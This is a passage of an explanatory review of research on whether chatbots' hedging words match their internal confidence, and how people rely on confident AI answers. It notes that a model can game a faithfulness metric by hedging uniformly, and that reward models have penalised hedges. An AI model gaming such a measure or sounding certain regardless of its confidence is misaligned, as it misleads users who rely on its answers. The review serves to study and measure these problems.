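where dec_n is how decisive the wording of claim n is and conf_n is the internal confidence in it. Take the reply "The pharmacy is open today, probably from 10 to 4", and suppose the wording scores 1.0 for "open today" and 0.7 for the hours. If 18 of the 20 new replies agree that it is open and 8 agree on the hours, the internal confidences are 0.9 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so the reply scores 0.8.

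A plain average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that is nearly always confident and never hedges. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten groups by internal confidence and give each group equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on the resulting measure, cMFG.

A model can raise its score on this measure by hedging on everything. If it words every claim as if it were fifty-fifty, and its internal confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between wording and confidence is 0.25. It then scores about 0.75, even though its hedges carry no information. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 could therefore mean that a model became better at marking its doubtful answers, or only that it began to hedge on every answer.

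A wrong answer can also get a perfect score for faithful wording if the model repeats it in all 20 replies and states it without hedging. The ratings of decisiveness are imprecise too, with a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings on short answers.

### Asking a model to hedge

With no instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on cMFG. They often wrote no hedges, even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. A simple request to express doubt raised scores somewhat, and its exact wording made little difference. With the best of five prompts for each set of questions, the models averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

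Liu and colleagues then tried prompts based on metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. In their method, MetaFaith, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions that told a model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. The method works with any chatbot that follows instructions, and it raised average scores by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. To find out which part of the instructions mattered, the researchers also tested a version that kept the hedging examples but left out the claims about self-awareness. The scores below are for PopQA, a set of trivia questions, with instructions written by GPT-4o.

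| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

For three of the four models, the examples alone produced at least two thirds of the gain. Telling a model that it can sense its own doubt added to the gain, but less than the "metacognitive" label suggests. No score is above 0.75, so the models could mostly have been hedging more often.

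The study also tested methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy, and some of them made its wording less faithful to its confidence. One method, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, lowered GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. Matching confidence to accuracy is a separate problem from matching wording to confidence, so solving one may not solve the other.

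### Do hedging words keep their meaning?

A model might use "probably" differently from people but still consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a regular user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models are this consistent in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

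For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences that contained it, treating the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. They then checked how well the values from one batch of questions predicted the model's confidence elsewhere.

The average error in judging a model's confidence from its hedges was between 0.08 and 0.16 within the same set of questions, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned what its hedges meant on one subject would misjudge its confidence by about 26 percentage points on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

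Part of this drift may come from the difficulty of the questions rather than careless wording. As the earlier table shows, even if a model's hedging habits stay the same, its hedged answers are wrong more often on harder subjects. Liu and Cohan found that the values of hedging phrases tended to rise and fall with accuracy across question sets, with correlations above 0.6 for several models.

For most models, phrases that went with higher confidence on one set of questions also did so on others, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it did not fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The father would probably do best to notice whether the chatbot hedged at all, and not to read much into the difference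 between "likely" and "possibly".

Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a metacognitive instruction like MetaFaith's. In all four, the confidence behind different phrases became more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of the values relative to their average fell from 0.29 to 0.13. One would expect this if such instructions work partly by making a model hedge more uniformly. The result is a good reason to interpret the MetaFaith scores cautiously, though it doesn't prove that the instructions work this way.

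### Doubt in written reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning often produce phrases such as "Wait, let me check that", which readers could easily take as signs of real doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared such wording with internal confidence in seven models, using five sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, science and law.

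The usual method does not suit long reasoning, because two attempts at a problem may have no steps in common. Gani and colleagues instead kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They also used two measures based on token probabilities, one of which also accounts for the model's activations and its confidence in earlier steps.

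The three measures gave different results for the same text. The correlation between decisive wording and confidence was 0.63 for the simpler token measure and 0.10 for the one based on repeated continuations, so how well a model's wording matches its uncertainty depends heavily on how that uncertainty is measured. The wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters got 63% of competition mathematics problems right and 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, but the decisiveness of its reasoning fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

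To isolate the effect of training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on two million examples of written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training and its faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64, but its internal confidence hardly changed (0.91 before, 0.93 after). Llama 3.1 8B changed similarly. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making the caution reflect their uncertainty.

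The two internal measures in this comparison may account for part of the finding, since they rely on token probabilities, and "Wait, let me check that" can be a very predictable string of tokens even when the answer is in doubt. The finding is stronger support for warning readers that hesitant phrases in a model's reasoning may only reflect the style of its training text. MetaFaith-style instructions raised the models' accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged on all three measures.

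### Training a model to hedge faithfully

Training has produced larger gains than prompting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to attach a faithful confidence score to each sentence, then had another model turn the scores into words.

In the first stage, the model writes several replies to each question, and the training reinforces the replies that earn more reward than the group's average. Most of this is ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for faithful scores, correct answers and the right format. The new element is that the model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. The training compares that prediction with the actual share of sentences whose score is close to the internal confidence:

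Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a reply is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its reinforcement by 1 + Z. This multiplier is 1.91 if the model predicts 80% when the actual share is 50%, and 2 if it predicts correctly.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten sets. They used a revised version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

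| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction | After rewriting as hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of Llama's gain. It produced no gain for Qwen on average, because what Qwen learned from PopQA did not carry over to most other tasks. Qwen's gain came from self-prediction. With MetaFaith instructions, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, though neither had been trained for this test.

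These results, which are above 0.75, are better evidence of informative hedging than the MetaFaith scores. The trained models' stated confidence followed their internal confidence at low levels as well as high ones, which could not happen if they hedged uniformly. Accuracy also rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen, whereas MetaFaith instructions lowered it by three and four points. Still, the trained Llama got 59% of the questions wrong, so readers would need to rely heavily on its hedges, which are only as reliable as the internal confidence they express.

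Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan of Yale University worked on all four of these studies, which rely at least partly on agreement among sampled answers. A flaw in that measure would affect all four, so it would help a lot if another group ran a test using checked answers to practical questions.

### How HealthBench treats uncertainty

In medicine, the right reply to an uncertain question is often neither a fact nor a refusal. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, allows for this by judging replies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written by physicians. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the test contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

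A rubric can reward behaviour that right-or-wrong marking misses. Suppose a mother asks whether her child's fever needs a doctor but doesn't mention the child's age. A rubric could give credit for asking the age, or for explaining how the advice depends on it, and withhold credit from a reply that only says "every child is different". The survey calls the first behaviour context-seeking, and reports that models remained unreliable at it and in replies about emergencies. It also reports that models' worst-case performance was a third lower than usual, even though average scores had doubled within a year.

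Rubrics of this kind are best at judging how a reply handles uncertainty about the patient. A physician can tell from the conversation that the symptoms fit two illnesses and that a good reply should mention both, but not how uncertain the model is about a dose it has just stated. A reply could therefore handle the ambiguous symptoms perfectly and still give a wrong dose without a hedge. Testing whether a model hedges when it is uncertain requires comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged statements across many answers.

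Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal, describes the company as training models to acknowledge their uncertainty while still offering their best guesses.

### Does hedging make answers less helpful?

A common objection to hedges is that they make answers longer and leave the reader to do the checking. This is true of blanket disclaimers, which take up space in every reply without helping the reader choose which answers to check. It is also true of vague wording, which can fill a paragraph without answering the question.

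The objection is weaker against hedges that vary with the chance of error, because most answers would have no hedge and the rest may need only one word. In the example above, the chatbot hedged on 20 answers in 100. Those hedges warned users about 12 of the 20 mistakes, but they also led to eight unnecessary calls, because the other eight hedged answers were right.

Human ratings suggest that some ways of hedging are better than others, but they do not show that a hedged answer is more helpful than a plain one. Raters preferred MetaFaith's replies to the comparison replies 83% of the time, and they found the rewritten hedges from the 2026 training study more helpful than those of an earlier training method 95% of the time. In both cases, the comparison replies came from methods that also aimed to express doubt.

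Adding a specific condition can make an answer longer but more helpful. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether they can enter a certain country on their current passport, and nine in ten have passports valid for long enough. "Yes" misleads one person in ten. "Probably" is accurate for the group, but it leaves everyone with the same 10% doubt. "Yes, unless it expires within six months" lets each person settle the question by checking the expiry date, which the chatbot doesn't need to know.

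Stating a condition helps only if the condition is correct. A model can make up a condition as easily as an opening time, and a made-up rule that passports must be valid for six more months could make someone pay for a new one they didn't need. A condition is useful if the reader can check it and would act on it. Some conditions, such as "unless circumstances change", are only disclaimers, and a list of fifteen exceptions would make the important one hard to find.

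Faithful calibration compares the decisiveness of a claim with the model's confidence in it, so a well-chosen condition gets no extra credit and might lose points if the rating model scores "unless" as doubt. For the father, the most helpful reply might be "10 to 4 according to last year's notice, so ring first if this year's isn't up yet", because he would then know what the answer is based on and when to doubt it.

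## How people read confident answers

Suppose the chatbot warns the father that the opening hours it gave come from last year's notice, and he drives to Mill Street without ringing first. The warning was accurate but didn't change what he did. Whether hedges prevent mistakes depends on how people read both the hedges and the many answers without them.

### Trust, reliance and overreliance

The father trusts the chatbot to the extent that he expects its answers to be right, and he relies on an answer when he acts on it. The attitude and the behaviour usually go together, but he might distrust the chatbot and still drive to the pharmacy because its phone line is busy, or trust it and ring anyway because his daughter is in pain.

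Overreliance is acting on a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting or rechecking a right one. Either can be reasonable. If a chatbot gets 95 questions in 100 right and nothing distinguishes the five wrong answers, someone who acts on every answer overrelies five times, yet that may still be their best policy. Whether people rely too much depends on what they could have known at the time and how hard it would have been to check.

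### What people think a model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal signals with people's confidence in the models' answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The internal signal was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter or, for trivia, P(True). Each model then explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of these explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the internal signal.

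Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference in calibration error between people and the model, and "discrimination gap" for the difference in AUROC. The table gives the AUROC figures.

| Model | Internal signal | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. They were also much worse calibrated than the models, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably explains some of the poor calibration. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions roughly evenly over levels of the models' internal confidence, which made doubtful answers more common than usual, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy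 would have looked overconfident. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on how people ranked the answers.

A second experiment, with 179 people, used explanations that expressed high, medium or low confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure"). Each explanation was long, short or just that one statement. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. People's confidence in the answers fell at each step from "sure" to "not sure", so they read the hedges as intended. But their confidence also rose with length, and the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the statement alone.

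This is a problem for anyone who tests a doubtful answer by asking the chatbot to explain it. Two paragraphs on how pharmacies arrange their holiday rotas would probably make the father more confident about the Mill Street pharmacy's hours, even if the explanation contained no evidence about those hours.

Each question in this experiment appeared with every wording, so the hedges had no connection with the internal signal. To estimate the effect of matching the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the signal. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, though people's calibration error generally stayed above the model's. The evidence for better discrimination was strong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and moderate for PaLM 2. These results are simulated, because no participant used a chatbot that hedged consistently. The benefit might be larger with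 such a chatbot, since people could learn that its hedges were informative.

When the wording of the model's answers matched its confidence, people judged the answers better but did not make better decisions. On the exam questions, people chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy stayed the same because people who recognised a doubtful answer had no better one to replace it with. Someone who can phone a person who knows the answer is in a stronger position.

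### The reliance game

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked people what they would do with an answer instead of what they thought of it. In an early version of their game, 25 people read questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...". For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

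Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both after strong wording such as "I'm certain it's" and after a plain statement such as "The answer is...". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They evidently read the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

Treating an unhedged answer as certain is sensible with a human adviser, since a pharmacist who was unsure of the hours would probably say so. It misleads people when a model leaves out hedges regardless of its internal signal. The nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 used strong or hedged wording in only 5% of their answers to ordinary prompts, so almost all their answers were in the plain form that people treated as certain.

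Post-training may have encouraged models to avoid hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested an openly available reward model, which scores replies during training, on questions about capitals followed by only the opening phrase of a reply. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strong wording 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human preference data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Strong wording was also slightly more common in the rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

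The raters tended to choose plain statements over hedged ones, but they showed no liking for emphatic wording, so this was not a general preference for certainty, as people sometimes summarise it. The differences are small, and the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways. The reward model's scores are better evidence that hedges themselves were penalised, because the replies differed only in their opening phrase. Training a chatbot on such scores would push it towards plain statements, which are just as persuasive as "I'm certain" without sounding boastful.

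### Learning what the wording is worth

Someone who uses a chatbot every day might learn how much to trust it. Zhou and colleagues tested this in longer games of 50 rounds, with 25 new players in each version and feedback after every decision. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so players would total zero whether they always relied on Marvin or never did.

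In the first version, Marvin used strong wording only when he was right and hedges only when he was wrong. Players at first relied on 94% of the strongly worded answers and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, the figures were 99% and nearly 1%. This is encouraging evidence that people don't simply ignore hedges.

In the second version, five of the first 20 answers were strongly worded but wrong, and players relied on 73% of such answers. This is overreliance by definition, but relying on strongly worded answers was not a bad strategy. The published figures imply that 15 of the first 20 answers were strongly worded and ten of those were right, so a player who relied on all 15 would have gained five points, the most anyone could expect from knowing only the wording.

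Marvin's wording was perfectly informative for the last 30 rounds, but players who had earlier met overconfident errors still made the right decision only 86% of the time. Players who had met hedges on right answers recovered to 98%. The first group relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the short game. If that rate held in the later rounds, it would explain only four or five of the 14 points by which they fell short of 100%. The rest must have come from looking up strongly worded answers that were right, so early overconfidence seems to have caused more underreliance than overreliance.

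The games probably overstate how well people learn. Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to screen out careless ones, but this would also remove people who tried and failed to learn. Players also got immediate feedback, and the wording kept the same meaning within each stage of the game. The father finds out within the hour whether the pharmacy is open, but someone who asks whether a mole needs a doctor may not find out for months. Liu and Cohan also found that what a model's hedges imply about its confidence can change between subjects, so asking twenty questions about opening hours may teach someone little about its answers on medicines.

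### Reliance in other languages

Languages differ in how often people hedge. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use strong wording more often. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how this affects people's reliance on language models. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person played a version of the short game, with 30 questions in that language and 30 in English.

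They define overreliance risk as the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on, multiplied by the share of such answers that are wrong. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

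GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but the same readers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. This is reasonable, because hedges are customary in Japanese. Making a chatbot hedge more often in Japanese might therefore do very little to protect readers.

The ranking in the last row covers only strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. Multiplying by these rates gives the chance that any given answer is strongly worded, wrong and relied on, which is about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese. Japanese is then no longer the worst. A full comparison would also include hedged answers, on which Japanese readers relied more. The reliance and error rates also come from different questions, since reliance was measured on capital cities and errors on exam questions.

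Rathi and colleagues took their questions from the original game, but their English figure of 66% is well below the original's 90% or so. The participants and phrases were different. People tended to rely on confident wording in both studies, but how much they did so depends on the reader and the model's exact phrasing.

### When the advice is wrong

In these games, people chose whether to accept an answer, and most did not know the right one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how advice affects people's answers and their willingness to abstain. They ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could abstain on any of them.

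Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in writing, and the model got them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, these participants queried the model live. In the others, they saw one of three stored replies to each question, picked at random.

Access to the model almost eliminated abstention. Abstentions fell from 36% to 6% of answers in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The later three experiments also recorded how many answers were right, and some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

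| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with access to the model were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2% against 27.5% across the three experiments). Since they could have ignored the model's advice, many must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

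Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Unpaid participants without the model were 29.6% confident on average and right 28% of the time, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. Those with the model were 75.9% confident and right 10% of the time. Asking for a confidence rating may have encouraged guessing, since people without the model abstained less in this experiment than in any other.

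Many participants probably copied the replies. By Marcoccia and colleagues' own answer key, one of the 18 stored replies was right (a green turtle) and another was partly right (white shirts with blue trim, where "white" was acceptable), although they describe the replies as incorrect. Someone who copied every reply would have scored 6% to 11% on average. The unpaid groups with the model scored 7% to 11%, and in experiments 2 and 3 they asked for advice on more than five of the six questions.

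In experiment 4, the advice appeared unrequested beside every question, much like an AI summary above search results. Abstention fell just as much. A confident answer can therefore replace "I don't know" even when people haven't sought a chatbot's opinion or decided to trust it.

Payment helped somewhat. With access to the model, paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and gave more right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but the prediction failed in all three experiments. Payment did not close the gap between people with and without the model. At the rates in experiment 3, paid participants would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions with the model and 3 cents without it, while abstaining on every question would have lost them nothing.

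### Does laboratory trivia exaggerate the effect?

Real chatbots are seldom wrong nine times in ten, as this one was, and participants had no reason to expect it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But people have to decide whether to follow advice before they know whether it is wrong. In the researchers' own tests, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered the same questions correctly, so someone used to such chatbots had reasonable grounds for confidence. The experiments show how people respond when a tool they have reason to trust fails, not how often it fails.

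The model's effect on people's accuracy would depend on how accurate its advice is. In experiment 3, unpaid people without the model got 28% of the questions right and about 40% wrong, and abstained on the rest. If people with a model copied its answers, they would get more questions right whenever its accuracy was above 28%, but fewer wrong only when it was above 60%. Between 28% and 60%, they would give more right answers and more wrong ones, because they would answer questions they would otherwise have abstained on. This assumes that people would keep copying the model, and nobody has yet tested whether they abstain as rarely when the advice is usually right.

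Another weakness of trivia is that people can't work out the colour of a football kit by thinking harder. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this with an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses short reasoning problems where the obvious answer is wrong but a little thought reveals the right one. Over three experiments with 1,372 participants, they secretly varied whether the AI's answers were correct. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and rewards for accuracy did not remove the effect.

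So people also rely too much on answers to questions that they have some means of answering themselves. It is unclear how much they do this when the consequences are personal. The risk of losing 10 cents gives people much less reason to be careful than a sick child does, and they may read an answer about a medicine far more warily than one about a turtle.

### Experts and people with time to check

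None of these studies tested experts. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who rated their own knowledge of a subject above and below 50%, and the two groups judged GPT-3.5's answers about equally well (AUROC 0.600 against 0.579). But self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for expertise, and the typical rating was low, from 30% to 45% depending on the subject. The participants also lacked the knowledge to improve on answers they doubted. Experts might do better because they can correct such answers, as when a pharmacist reads "I'm not sure of this dose" and supplies the right one.

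The studies also provide little evidence about people who have time to check. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and Zhou's players only said that they would look something up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone consulted another source. But they cite older research on automated aids in which people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for accuracy. Their own results with payment fit that finding.

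Technion's *Who says that's true?* followed 30 people as they used both Google and generative AI to search for answers to everyday questions about science, health and food, and found that they checked information differently when it came from AI. The sample is small, but the questions are much closer to practical advice than film trivia is.

Having time to check helps only if people think checking is worth the trouble. In the earlier example, a call takes ten minutes and a wasted journey takes forty, so the father should ring if he thinks the hours are more than 25% likely to be wrong. If he is about 76% confident in them, like the unpaid participants who had the model, he expects to waste 9.6 minutes on average by going without ringing, so he doesn't ring. But if the answer is wrong nine times in ten, as theirs were, he would waste 36 minutes on average.

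## Weighing sources and evidence

If the chatbot's answer includes a link, the father can check the answer by opening the page, which takes perhaps a minute and is quicker than a phone call. How much he learns depends on how the claim in the answer relates to that page.

### Repeated, cited, supported and verified claims

A repeated claim appears in many places. A cited claim has a reference or link next to it. The cited page supports the claim if a careful reader would find the claim there, or something that implies it. A verified claim has been checked against a source that could have shown it to be false.

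A real page with a working link can fail to support the sentence that cites it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reproduces part of a Medical News Today article whose headline links artificial sweeteners with a 13% higher risk of cancer. Suppose a chatbot cites that article for the claim "Aspartame raises your risk of cancer by 13%." The article mentions both aspartame and the 13%, but the figure is for people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners in general. The study was also observational, so it found an association but left the causal claim unverified, since heavy users may differ from other people in ways that affect their risk. The article would support the sentence "One large study found a 13% higher risk of cancer among heavy users of artificial sweeteners."

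Repetition adds evidence only if the sources are independent. Wan and colleagues pair the sweetener article with one from Reuters, which they use as evidence for the opposite answer. The Reuters article mentions a French study of 100,000 adults that also found a slightly higher risk, probably the same study that the sweetener article draws on. If so, the two articles rest partly on the same research, even though they are used to support opposite answers.

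Some invented figures show how much independence matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a page on the subject is right 80% of the time. After reading one page that makes the claim, a reader should think it 80% likely. If three independent pages make it, the probability is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 0.985

If two of the three pages copied the claim from the other, the probability is still 80%. A chatbot's answer with three links looks the same whether or not the pages copied the claim.

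### What can fail between the question and the citation

When the father asks whether the pharmacy on Mill Street is open today, a chatbot with retrieval writes a search query, chooses among the results, reads one or more pages, writes an answer and attaches a link, and each of these steps can fail in a different way.

| Step | What can fail | What the father could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The search leaves out the town or the holiday | The page is about another town or lists only ordinary weekdays |
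| Choice of source | The system picks a directory instead of the pharmacy's own notice | The publisher has no direct knowledge of the hours |
| Reading | The model takes the hours from the wrong row of a table | The page and the answer give different hours |
| Statement | The model drops a condition, such as "pre-ordered prescriptions only" | The page has a condition that the answer lacks |
| Citation | The link goes to the pharmacy's home page, but the hours came from a directory | The hours are nowhere on the linked page |

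If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 77% of the time. Comparing the answer with the linked page catches most errors in reading, statement and citation. It is less effective against a bad query or a bad choice of source, because a sentence can match a page that is the wrong one or out of date. Models have also invented references in health answers, which a reader can discover by trying to find them.

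The slant of a query may matter less than expected. Wan and colleagues searched Google for opposing statements on each question, such as that aspartame is safe and that it is harmful, and the two searches returned many of the same pages. But they collected the top 20 results for each statement, and a chatbot that reads only three or four could still get a one-sided selection.

### Which pages models follow

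Wan and colleagues also studied what a model does when the pages disagree. They gave it one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and told it to answer using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported. For example, if a paragraph is paired with six opposing paragraphs, each in both possible orders, and the model gives its answer in nine of the twelve trials, its win rate is 75%.

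Relevance to the question affected win rates most. Adding a line at the top of a paragraph to state that the text was about the question raised the paragraph's win rate substantially, even though the line contained no evidence. Scientific references and a confident tone had little effect or lowered the win rate.

Wan and colleagues see this as a failure to weigh evidence as people do, but ignoring references is partly sensible, because the models could not look them up and anyone can add references to a false paragraph. Responding to a line that repeats the question is harder to defend, because a website's owner can easily add one to every page. The experiment could not show whether models favour reputable publishers, because the researchers did not include web addresses or publication dates. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, were also from 2023, so the results are now mainly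 of historical interest.

When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, the ratings had little relation to the win rates. A chatbot's rating of a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much that source affects its answers. This finding is still worth testing on current models.

More recent studies have varied the apparent source of a claim. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York put more than three million queries to 20 models and found that the models were more likely to accept false medical claims worded as a doctor would write them than those in social media posts. Giving doctors more weight is a reasonable default, but their style is easy to imitate, and a model that can't confirm who wrote a text can judge the source only by its style.

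Labels can mislead people too. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments were labelled as written by a human, an AI or both together. The labels biased people's ratings more than the models'. The models did better in this respect, since an argument's logic doesn't depend on who wrote it, though the source matters a great deal for a claim about something like opening hours.

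### Rating news outlets

A model could judge a source by its reputation instead of its wording. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, which comes from what third parties report about it. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models have learned much about sources' reputed credibility from their training text.

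Loru and colleagues gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the replies with ratings from NewsGuard, whose assessors follow fixed rules on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rates unreliable. They did worse on the outlets it rates reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick called 35% unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets, which the researchers think probably reflects associations in the training text.

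A high rate of false alarms would be a problem in a search, where most results may come from reliable outlets. If 90 of 100 pages were reliable, a model that catches 97% of the unreliable pages and wrongly flags 32% of the reliable ones would flag about 39 pages, about 29 of them reliable.

Two of the models did nearly as well with only the outlet's web address as they did with its homepage. Loru and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The researchers suggest that models may be recalling associations instead of assessing content. They use the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

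That interpretation is a little harsh, because a reputation is real evidence. A librarian who knows a newspaper's record can also rate it without reading today's front page. The more serious limitation is that a reputation belongs to an outlet, while the father needs to know about one claim. A good newspaper can print the wrong opening hours, and a small pharmacy's website may have no reputation for a model to recall. In that case, it is sensible for the model to decline to rate the site. Yang and Menczer (2024) found in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* that larger models declined more often than smaller ones.

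Ordinary readers may be no better at rating outlets. Loru and colleagues had 50 people and a system based on Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluate Italian news sites. Both chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both usually ranked factual accuracy first. The system tended to rank transparency about ownership in its top three, whereas people often put it last and gave more weight to tone and writing style.

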